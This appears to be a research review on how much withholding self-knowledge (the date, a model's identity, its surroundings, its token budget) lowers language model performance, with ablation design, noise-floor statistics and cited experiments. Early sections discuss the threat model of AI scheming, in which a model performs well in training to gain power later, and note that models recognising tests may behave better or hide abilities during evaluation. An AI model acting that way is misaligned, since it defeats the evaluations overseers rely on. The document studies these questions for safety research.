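# Measuring how much self-knowledge improves language model task performance

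## Why knowing its own situation might help a model

Situational awareness is a language model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A model with high situational awareness can report that it is a language model, which company trained it, roughly what the date is, and whether a question comes from a customer or a test. Self-knowledge is the part that concerns the model itself, meaning what it is, what it knows and what it can do. Some researchers would like to keep models from having such knowledge for safety reasons. Others respond that this would make models worse at their jobs, and how much worse is an empirical question.

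*Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), gives the fullest account of the worry that an AI might scheme, meaning that it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Situational awareness is one of his prerequisites for scheming, because the AI must understand that people are training it and what the training rewards. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat more than human ability, trained by standard methods. A more immediate problem, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

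### How a model comes by facts about itself

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the training text at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, web pages, archives and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web. Chat training then turns the base model into an assistant. In a common method, people compare answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

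A user sends the finished assistant a prompt, the text it works from. Companies usually put a system prompt at the top, with standing instructions and facts. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can use a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, read the result and act again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or prompts.

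Carlsmith separates general information about the world, which includes how machine learning works, from self-locating information, which tells a particular model where it fits in that world, such as what sort of model it is, which laboratory is training it, on what reward signal, and when. A model could recite how developers train language models without knowing that the description applies to it. Nor can a model be sure of its situation from text addressed to it. In a footnote, Carlsmith invented a sentence telling any language model training on it that it is at OpenAI, on a certain server. Several companies may well have that sentence in their training data by now, and he warned the model that it might be Google's.

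The models tested in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) knew a little about how AI assistants behave in general but hardly anything about how they themselves differed from other assistants. The paper measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, of such things as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back, then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But a model's answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35.

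In practice, general knowledge about AI systems may often be enough. On the one evaluation of plain ability, Blandfort and Pawar found that models largely agree about which subjects are hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. A model that knew what AI systems generally find difficult could judge its own chances on that evaluation quite well without knowing which model it is.

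A model can learn about its situation in several ways. Pretraining text says a lot about language models because it comes largely from the web, so some researchers propose removing text about AI from the data. However, that text predates the model's release, so it can describe earlier systems but not this one in use. Chat training adds stock answers such as the model's name and maker. Carlsmith grants that a model may only have memorised these answers, but he is wary of relying on that explanation once the model uses the same facts coherently elsewhere. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared base models with their chat-trained versions and found that chat training strengthens self-knowledge the base models already have.

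The prompt is the easiest route to inspect because some companies publish theirs. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps give its model Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's published prompt for one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, also named the model and its family and listed the web, mobile and desktop interfaces through which people reach it. The software developer Simon Willison notes that almost every provider's models are given the date and their identity. He adds that Anthropic's prompts apply only in its own apps. A programmer who calls the same model directly gets it without them, so the same weights are used both with and without the date.

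A model can learn some facts only from its system prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. The system prompt of a later model, Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the episode and states that Claude has no other source for it, because it happened after the training data ended.

The remaining way for a model to learn about its situation is through live signals, such as a clock, a directory listing, an error message or a count of tokens used. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets a developer cap the tokens an agent can use over a whole run, including its thinking and tool results. The remaining budget changes with every step, so the model can't get the current figure from its training text or an opening prompt.

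The dispute is over how much worse a model does on a task when someone withholds a fact from it and changes nothing else. The size of the drop depends on the fact, the task and the model. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and took office on January 20, 2025. Without that line, the model combined its old knowledge of Trump's false claim to have won in 2020 with its ignorance of later events, and denied that he was president. The prompt for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026, no longer includes the line, and leaving it out presumably makes that model's answers no worse. The missing fact here was a general one about the world, but a model with no sense of how much time has passed since its training is prone to the same kind of error.

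Researchers disagree about what counts as situational awareness, which makes its overall value harder to measure. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, distinguishing between contexts (such as a test and real use), understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. Neither the date nor the remaining budget has its own level, although an assistant plainly needs to know both. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, criticises studies of situational awareness for conflating calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often the model is right), memorisation, consistency of behaviour and true self-modelling. An experiment that removes one specific fact avoids most of this confusion.

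### The butler and the programmer

Carlsmith begins his argument that situational awareness is useful with a robot butler, which he offers as an extreme example, not a forecast. The butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what its abilities are to judge which jobs it can take on. He thinks the default way to build such a machine is to give it roughly the awareness that a human butler has.

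Carlsmith then considers an assistant without a body, one that is only software on someone's computer. It still has to keep track of the time, the situation it is acting in and the person it is acting for. To be useful, it needs access to email, a calendar and probably the live internet, where it can also read how its own maker trains models. That access makes it difficult to keep the relevant facts from the assistant. Developers who want assistants to work well in such settings will also tend to train them there, perhaps continuing after release with real users' conversations. This training builds the awareness into the model itself, so it no longer depends on the prompt. Carlsmith concludes that certain kinds of advanced AI will have fairly full-blown situational awareness by default, unless people make active and informed efforts to prevent it.

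This argument rests on intuition, as he acknowledges by calling the question ripe for empirical work. It covers some facts much better than others. The butler needs to know the time and where it is in the room, but its duties don't require it to know that it is a neural network, which firm trained it or what that training rewarded, which are the facts a schemer would use. The argument extends to these more worrying facts because an assistant with a browser can look them up as well as the harmless ones. It therefore gives strong reason to think that withholding deployment context (the date, the user, the tools) would substantially hurt performance, but much weaker reason to think the same about withholding a model's identity or the details of its training. Knowledge of its own abilities is both useful and worrying, because a butler needs it to decide which jobs to take on and a schemer would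 need it to decide when to act.

Carlsmith adds that hiding a fact gets harder as models improve, because a capable model can work out what it hasn't been told. An assistant that isn't given the date may find it in a file's timestamp or an email header. If a model recovers the missing fact, its score will not fall, and researchers could wrongly conclude that not knowing the fact does little harm.

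Carlsmith makes a large exception for coding, where he writes that situational awareness is "less clearly necessary". The same may be true of some AI safety research, such as producing new alignment work, helping to interpret neural networks, or patching security holes. If GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, lacked situational awareness, it also supports his point, because it did a great deal of sophisticated work. Carlsmith therefore calls avoiding situational awareness an important path to explore, but he does not count on it working.

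The exception fits coding agents less well. A request for a single self-contained function supplies all the context the model needs, but an agent working through a whole project has to know which files exist, which tools it may call and what it has already tried. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with its coding tool Claude Code, in which a 4,200-token system prompt on behaviour, tool use and formatting is the first thing to load into a 200,000-token window. All of this concerns the agent's surroundings and how it should work in them. Nothing in the nature of coding suggests that the agent would also write a worse patch if it mistook itself for another company's model.

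### Does predicting text reward self-knowledge?

Pretraining looks like the clearest case of a task that needs no self-knowledge, since the network only has to continue documents that other people wrote, mostly about other things. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call the incentive to become situationally aware "only minimally relevant" to performance at this stage. They still expect models to gain this awareness, because understanding its own place in the world would eventually help a model predict machine learning papers, what AI labs do, the text of other AI systems, and any of its own earlier output that appeared in the data.

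Jacob Pfau objected in the comments that the gain should grow as developers clean their data more strictly. His *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* describes a mechanism. Developers commonly delete duplicate passages before training. Suppose they delete every passage that matches an earlier one for K tokens in a row. If the model is then given K − 1 tokens in a row that it has seen before, the next token must differ from the one that followed last time, because otherwise developers would have deleted the passage. Ordinarily, a passage that begins like an earlier one will probably continue like it. A model that remembers the earlier passage and has read a description of the cleaning can instead apply the deletion rule and shift probability to other tokens.

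The gain on such a token is considerable. If the model would have given the old continuation probability p, spreading p proportionally over the alternatives multiplies the probability of each by 1/(1 − p). The prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the true token's probability, falls by −ln(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the true token becomes ten times as probable and the error drops by about 2.3. But such tokens must be rare, and Pfau does not expect his assumptions ever to hold exactly. One reader pointed out that a network might more easily learn to avoid repeats directly, without using any knowledge of how its data was prepared.

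Hubinger replied to Pfau that situational awareness matters in pretraining, but less than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts in the world and training rewards the results. They disagree about the size and timing of the effect. If Hubinger is right about the size, a base model without self-knowledge would predict text almost as well as one with it, and the lack of self-knowledge would mainly hurt the performance of assistants and agents.

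### What deployers have reason to supply

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short forum post, argues that the companies and programmers who use models will give them context regardless of what safety researchers prefer, because more information about its environment helps a model navigate it. The post gives the example of a programmer who loads an entire project, including its history, into Claude Code. Developers can reduce awareness by leaving out context, supplying false information or altering the model's internal activity directly. The post predicts that people will use these methods in evaluations, where a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, and in a few real settings, such as blind reviews, where people want an information barrier. In nearly all other settings, people have an incentive to tell the model more.

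This argument is persuasive as a forecast of what companies will do, but it is poor evidence of how much each fact is worth. The date takes up only a few tokens, so a company would include it even for a very small benefit. Its presence in nearly every system prompt therefore shows only that the benefit is not zero. The project history is stronger evidence because it is long and people load it anyway, but most of it is about the task and very little is about the model. Companies also have no commercial incentive to include facts that no customer would pay for, such as how the model was trained, unless leaving them out turns out to harm the work.

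If Carlsmith is right about both the butler and the programmer, no single number will describe the effect of withholding self-knowledge from a model. Hiding the date should hurt an assistant that books meetings but not one that proves theorems. An agent on a long job should do worse if it cannot see its remaining budget, which a model answering one short question doesn't need. Hiding a model's name should worsen its answers to questions about itself and affect little else. The effect of knowing its own abilities is the hardest to predict. This knowledge should help wherever a model must decide whether to attempt a task, ask for help or decline, unless a general sense of what AI systems find hard already provides most of the benefit.

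## How an experiment can price a single fact

The cost of withholding a fact is a difference between two averages. Take a set of n tasks, run the same model on all of them twice, and change only whether the prompt contains fact i. If s(q, i) is the score on task q with the fact and s(q, 0) is the score without it, then

C(i) = (1/n) · Σ [s(q, i) − s(q, 0)], summed over all n tasks.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the scores are 1 and 0, and C(i) is the change in the share of correct answers. A positive value means the model does worse without the fact. This experiment is an ablation, meaning that it adds or removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. The result holds only for the model, tasks and wording of the fact that were tested.

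Adding a fact to a prompt also adds text, which makes it hard to keep everything else fixed. For example, a date line makes the prompt longer and changes how it starts, and either change could alter the model's answers.

### Four versions of the prompt

A careful experiment compares four versions of the prompt: one with the true fact, one with no fact, one with irrelevant text of equal length, and one with a false statement in the same form.

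The score with the true fact minus the score with no fact is C(i), the gain a company would see from adding the line. Irrelevant text minus no fact measures the effect of extra text regardless of its content, and true fact minus irrelevant text measures the effect of the fact's content. The false fact tests whether the model uses the line at all. If a wrong date changes the answers no more than an irrelevant line does, the model is probably ignoring the date. True minus false compares prompts that match almost word for word, but it overstates the loss from withholding the fact whenever a misinformed model does worse than an uninformed one, as when an assistant given the wrong date books the wrong day instead of asking.

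Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran three of these arms to test whether a page of machine-written guidance helps models with data-science tasks. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no guidance, 67.5% with guidance, and 66.9% with a page of nearly the same length (within 1%) about setting up office supplies. So the guidance appears to lower the pass rate by 0.8 points compared with no guidance, and raise it by 0.6 points compared with the office-supplies page. The 95% interval for that 0.6-point gain, roughly the range of plausible true values given the data, runs from −2.2 to +3.4, so Huang could not distinguish the gain from zero.

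The control matters much more in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), where a model saw candidate solutions before giving its own answer. Solutions to unrelated problems, at similar length, lowered accuracy by 16.4 points compared with no solutions. Relevant solutions did 4.5 points better than unrelated ones, though the interval for that difference includes zero. Relevant solutions therefore did about 12 points worse than no solutions, and a researcher who compared only those two conditions would have attributed the drop to the solutions' content. The unrelated solutions were not a neutral control, however, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers the model gave after seeing them matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

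The choice of filler can decide the result. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gave a small model 4,096 tokens of padding before questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with neutral prose and 36.0% with blank space. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found that length alone greatly reduced performance, even when models could retrieve everything relevant. But in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), success rates stayed broadly similar when sentences such as "The grass is green" were repeated until the prompt had more than doubled in length. Readable, neutral prose looks like the safest filler. A date takes so few tokens that length hardly matters, and the natural control is another short line of the same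 form. For a remaining budget that changes at every step, the control would be a counter of something irrelevant.

A false fact can distort the results if it is too implausible. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) searched for dates that would most disrupt six open models. Telling Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that it was January 17, 3846 lowered its score on a selection of MMLU questions by 36.5 points. Of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong, 33 contained refusal language. One reply cited a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current year of 3846. Using that date as the false arm would mostly measure the model's reaction to an absurd prompt. A believable date, wrong by a week or a year, avoids this.

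A false fact can also raise scores. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents labelled with the website they came from, then put suitable website names, some invented, before test questions. The average score over ten tasks rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The labels were false, since the questions did not come from those sites, but a label that suggests a quiz site presumably steers the model towards the kind of text in which answers are correct. A statement about the model itself could work the same way. If a prompt that calls a model a leading system raises its score, the experimenter still has to show that a false claim of the same kind would not.

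### How far scores move when nothing relevant changes

Any change to a prompt changes some answers. The noise floor is the change in score that an irrelevant edit produces, and a fact must change the score by more than that before we can credit it with an effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the fullest measurement of the noise floor in *Dating the Model*, where they changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024.

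The researchers ran nine models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on six datasets. Three were multiple choice: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The others were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short Python functions, graded by running them) and machine translation. The researchers used one of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, to check every question, and it found none whose answer depended on the date. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical outputs, so any change in score came from the date.

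| Benchmark | Average gap between best and worst date (points) | Largest gap for any model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | 4.81 | 7.32 |

Scores on the three multiple-choice sets changed by an average of 2.52 points. Translation scores changed by an average of 1.5 to 1.9 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The order of the top five models on MMLU changed between June 26 and June 27.

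No date was consistently better. If some dates helped, two models should tend to do well on the same days, but they moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, close to the 50% expected by chance. Scores also did not drift over the year, as the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure of. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when that answer stayed the same all year, and 42% when it did not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain the larger gaps on GSM8K by the length of the answers. A model that writes out its working has many chances to choose a different word early on, and the rest of the solution follows from that word.

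The experiment also included the multiple-choice questions with no date. In all 27 combinations of model and dataset, the score fell inside the range of the dated scores. So withholding the date did not detectably lower scores on questions unrelated to time. However, at least for the models released in 2025, the comparison was between no date and a false one.

These gaps are too large to serve as the noise floor for an ordinary experiment, because each is the difference between the best and worst of about 366 scores, and that difference tends to grow with the number of scores. With 366 independent draws from a bell curve, the expected gap between highest and lowest is nearly six standard deviations. An experimenter who compares one prompt with another makes only two draws, which would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average.

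For one case, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.78% across dates. The model scored about 67%, so the standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The best and worst dates differed by 2.11 points, more than three times as much. Six wordings of the system prompt gave the same 0.78%, and changing the order of the answer options gave 0.75%. The date seems to have no special effect here beyond that of changing the prompt.

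Zahran and colleagues tested 96 questions from each of four benchmarks. The score changed by a median of 2.3 points between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, and by 6.2 points between the two dates with the most different scores, out of the 14 or 15 they scored. A median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but these switches largely cancelled out in the total score. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many prompts the computer processed at once (4.2%).

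The noise floor also depends on the number of questions. The appendix to *Dating the Model* lists the sizes of the full datasets, which are 14,042 questions for MMLU, 1,319 for GSM8K and 164 for HumanEval, but the published gaps suggest that some runs used far fewer. A score on 164 questions can only change in steps of 1/164, and all nine HumanEval gaps are multiples of that. But eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, and seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K gap of 9.85 points, for example, is 13/132, while the nearest gaps possible with 1,319 questions are 9.78 and 9.86. The paper does not mention subsets, so their use is only an inference.

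If the count of 132 questions is right, each GSM8K run used about a tenth of the benchmark. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the average gap of 7.75 points might be closer to 2.5 on the full set, assuming that the date affects each question independently. GSM8K's longer answers would still explain part of the contrast with MMLU, because cutting MMLU from 285 questions to 132 would raise its average gap only from 2.30 points to about 3.4. Experimenters should measure the noise floor on the same questions they use to test the fact, since a smaller test will give too high a figure and a larger test too low a figure.

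### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions twice, once with some fact and once without it. The fact turns 40 wrong answers into right ones and 25 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rises by (40 − 25)/500, or 3 percentage points.

To judge whether chance could produce such a gain, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question. Here that difference is +1 for 40 questions, −1 for 25 and 0 for the rest. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary from one random set of questions to another, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of n:

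SE = √(40 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 points.

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.15 to 6.15 points, which just includes zero. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses for paired comparisons, leads to the same conclusion. It uses only the 65 changed answers, since answers that stay the same carry no information about a difference. Its statistic is (|40 − 25| − 1)²/(40 + 25), or about 3.0, which is below the usual threshold of 3.84.

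Pairing the questions makes the estimate much more precise. Some questions are hard with or without the fact, and subtracting question by question removes that shared difficulty. Suppose the model got 60% right without the fact and 63% with it. If someone compared the two percentages as if they came from different sets of questions, the standard error would be about 3.1 points and the interval would run from −3 to 9. Without pairing, the experiment would need three to four times as many questions to reach the same precision.

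Even with pairing, small effects take many questions to detect. If the fact corrects 8% of answers and makes another 5% wrong, a true gain of 3 points, an experiment needs about 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of producing a confidence interval that excludes zero. If the true gain is 1 point and the same 13% of answers change, it needs about 10,000. A test with 100 or 200 questions that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't show that the fact is worthless. Miller also warns that related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading benchmark, accounting for this tripled the standard error. Agent tasks that share a codebase could have the same problem.

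The interval accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but it does not show that the fact's meaning caused the gain. At the median rate that Zahran and colleagues found, swapping one date for another would change about 33 of 500 answers, half as many as the fact changed. Those changes would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net difference of around 6 answers, compared with the 15 observed. To separate the effect of the fact's meaning from the effect of changing the prompt at all, the experimenter can write the true fact in several ways, write several irrelevant lines, and compare the average scores of the two sets.

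Four arms also give six possible pairs to compare, and the more comparisons someone makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two conditions and combines the pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by six, which in the example widens the interval to 3 points plus or minus about 4.2. An experimenter who names the one comparison of interest in advance, usually the true fact against irrelevant text, does not need this correction.

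### When the model has the fact anyway

All of this assumes that the model in the no-fact arm lacks the fact, but the fact can leak in from outside the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, through a commercial provider with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access. The model still correctly answered that the date was July 10, 2026, because the provider had inserted it. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. One leaderboard's logs for a Llama model show prompts dated July 26, 2024 for a run on September 27, because the software fell back on a built-in date. That run could not serve as a no-date arm, because the model had been given a false date.

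An agent can also look the fact up with a command or a search. Removing the clock or the browser prevents this but changes the agent's tools as well as its knowledge, so the arm given the true fact has to lose them too. A capable model may infer the fact from file timestamps, as Carlsmith expected. A model may also remember the fact from training. For example, deleting a model's name from the prompt doesn't remove the name that chat training put into its weights.

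Telling a model to disregard what it remembers works poorly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest happened after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups equally badly, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. When the models wrote out their reasoning, over 98% of it contained no forbidden fact, but their forecasts of the earlier events were still too good.

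A comparison between two models is evidence against the later events simply being harder to predict. On the same questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events after both cutoffs. A model told to "pretend you do not know which model you are" would probably also keep using much of that knowledge.

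Leaks of this kind push the measured effect of withholding a fact towards zero. If the model recovers the fact on a share r of the tasks and then does as well as if it had been told, the experiment will measure (1 − r) · C(i). A fact that adds 6 points will seem to add only 3 if the model works it out half the time. The smaller figure is right for an operator who only wants to drop a line from the prompt, but not for a safety proposal that needs the model not to know the fact. Asking the model for the fact in every arm of the experiment will catch the most obvious leaks, but Li and colleagues' experiment shows that knowledge can affect answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

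### Deleting a fact or training without it

Leaks make a fact look less useful than it is, but a model's training can make it look more useful. A model trained with a fact always in its prompt may do badly without it merely because the prompt is unfamiliar.

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest numbers, using models of 1.6 billion parameters and the website labels described above. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7 on the ten tasks. A model trained with a label on every document, then tested without any, averaged 50.3. At least 5.4 points of the second model's shortfall came from how it was trained, because the first model also lacked the labels. Testing only the second model could therefore overstate the value of the information in the labels. When the labels were dropped for the last 10% of training, the score rose to 56.7, higher than that of the model that never saw a label.

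*Dating the Model* suggests that the date causes little trouble of this kind, because scores without it stayed within the usual range. A long block of identity and instructions that a company has used throughout chat training could cause more.

Researchers who study which inputs a neural network relies on have met the same difficulty. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when deleting part of the input lowers accuracy, the cause may be the lost information or that the altered input is unlike anything in training. It proposes deleting the same parts from the training data, retraining the model and then testing it. But this answers a somewhat different question, because a retrained model can compensate for what was deleted. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove for a simple network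 that removing even a tiny fraction of the training data can make it learn a useful feature that the original network never had. By analogy, a language model trained without some fact might learn to rely on other cues, and a test that only edits the prompt would miss this.

A model can't fully compensate for a missing fact when nothing else in the input supplies the same information. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing how each text was generated. Both kinds of model predicted the next token equally well when tested without labels, but the models trained with labels did substantially better when the labels were included in the test.

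So the performance lost without a fact can depend on whether the model was trained with it. A company that wants to remove a line from a finished model's prompt needs to know how much performance drops when the line is deleted, which it can measure in an afternoon. A developer who wants to build a model that never has the fact needs to know how much performance drops when the model is trained without it, and each estimate takes at least one new training run. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition even at 1.6 billion parameters, though they give reasons to expect little variation between runs.

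## Telling a model the date, its identity and its surroundings

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues detected no loss in performance when they withheld the date on questions unrelated to time, so any benefit from giving the date has to come from questions whose answers change over time. Researchers have tested such questions in some detail, but they have done less work on describing a model's surroundings to it and hardly any on telling it its identity.

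### The year a model assumes

A model that isn't told the date still behaves as if it were in a particular year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find out which year. The first gives a model the text "In 1960 there" and compares the probability that the next word is a past-tense verb (was, were) with the probability that it is a present or future one (is, are, will). It repeats this for each year from 1950 to 2050 and treats the first year for which the past tense is less likely as the model's implied current year. The second test asks the model for the year, using ten prompts such as a request for a story that opens with the current year.

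The grammar of base models gave a good estimate of when their training data ended, off by 0.85 years on average across 13 models. Asking directly for the year worked badly. The answers of one small base model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After chat training, it answered all ten prompts with 2023, the year its training data ended.

A chat model without a date answers as if the present were roughly when its training data ended, and its error grows the longer people use it. Removing dates from chat training does not stop this. The researchers dropped every training conversation that contained a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, and the model then consistently gave the year as 2021. When they instead added 200 to every four-digit number, it gave the year as 2223.

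Stating the year in the system prompt can correct the year a model gives while barely changing its verb tenses. Researchers told models that the current year was one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with such prompts stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B, stated every year correctly, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time. A model that can repeat the date on request may therefore not use it in the rest of its answers, although most of the years tested were implausible and choosing verb tenses is not a practical task in itself.

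### An old map and a new one

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this on facts that people do look up, using a reform that reduced Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025. They asked 67 models which province various wards, the smallest administrative units, belong to. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform. Twenty models met this standard. Yet when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 still answered based on the old provinces, giving only the new province for at most 11% of those wards.

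Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month got most models that had learned of the reform to switch to the new map, and six models reached 100%. The added words had almost no effect on most models that had never learned of it.

Phan and Nguyen could run a direct ablation on one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta whose prompt template automatically states its training cutoff and today's date. The model gave only the new province for 55% of wards with this text and 9% without it. When they kept the text but changed the date to one before the reform, 99% of answers gave only the old province. This makes it fairly clear that the date itself mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

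Phan and Nguyen then moved the same date around. They used 80 questions that named a ward and its old district but not its province, and they put the date in the system prompt, the question, an earlier turn of the conversation or the result of a tool that reports the date. Some models name both provinces, so the paper mostly reports how often an answer gave only the old province and how often it gave the new one first. The second figure is the closest to accuracy. These are the results with reasoning switched off, meaning that the models answered without first writing out their working:

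| Where the date appeared | Old province only | New province first |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | at most 22% |
| System prompt ("today is") | 68–100% for ten of 12 models, 19% and 31% for the others | 0–30% for those ten |
| Earlier turn or tool result | 69–99% | 1–28% |
| Question ("as of") | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other | 14–96% |

Companies usually put the date in the system prompt, where it did little to prevent outdated answers. GPT-6 gave outdated answers 74 points less often with an "as of" date in the question than with today's date in the system prompt. The wording explains some of this difference, but the position seems to matter more. Moving the same "today is" sentence into the question helped six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points, whereas an "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made one worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that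 a date in the system prompt may indicate when the model is running, while a date in the question limits what the user is asking about.

Reasoning helped most when the date was in the question. Seven of the eight models tested with both never gave only the old province. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70–78% of their answers.

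Letting a model fetch the date itself was no better. Without reasoning, five of six models never called the date tool available to them. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of questions and gave the old province every time. Its share of outdated answers fell to 29% only when it could reason and was told to call the tool.

Phan and Nguyen planned the placement tests after seeing their first results, and most of the figures come from single runs. They estimate that 80 questions can reveal only differences of about 20 points or more. The results are also very noisy, since adding "you are a helpful assistant" moved some of them by up to 45 points. The advantage of a date in the question still held when they repeated the comparison on 300 wards with six models, and outdated answers fell by 12 to 76 points.

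Adding a prefix with no content raised accuracy by at most 5 points on questions that left out the province, so extra text alone does not explain the gain from adding a date. But for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the word "currently" worked as well as a date, even though it gives a model no information about its own situation. These three models needed only a hint that the question was about the present, which a user could supply with one word, so the gain from adding a date overstates how much they lose without one.

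Some of the outdated answers are also defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85–93% of the names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of them, so this explanation fits only some of the models.

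Base models also tend to prefer older facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new chief executive replacing an old one. When a model favoured the old name but could produce the new one, starting the question with a date recovered the new name 61–81% of the time. Much of this success comes from how the researchers selected cases, because they included only those in which a dated question had already favoured the new name. Such cases made up 4–10% of the changes for which the model could produce the new name, so the average gain across all those changes would be far smaller.

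### Dates that models receive and do not use

Telling a model a date from before its cutoff seems to improve its scores very little. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) wrote up to 922 questions about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and about disease outbreaks, whose answers had all changed over time. They tested 12 models with and without a "current date" chosen at random from before the model's cutoff. The published scores were 0.9 points higher with the date, on average, across the 36 combinations of model and subject, and individual changes ranged from −4.5 to +4.7. The largest changes were on the outbreak questions, where they amount to six to eight answers.

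The models often had the newer fact even when they gave an outdated answer. In a third to almost half of these cases, depending on the subject, they picked the current answer from a list of options. A date inside the training period may give a model no reason to prefer the latest version, whereas the Vietnamese dates fell after the change. Telling the models exactly which product and property a question concerned helped more, by about 4 points on average.

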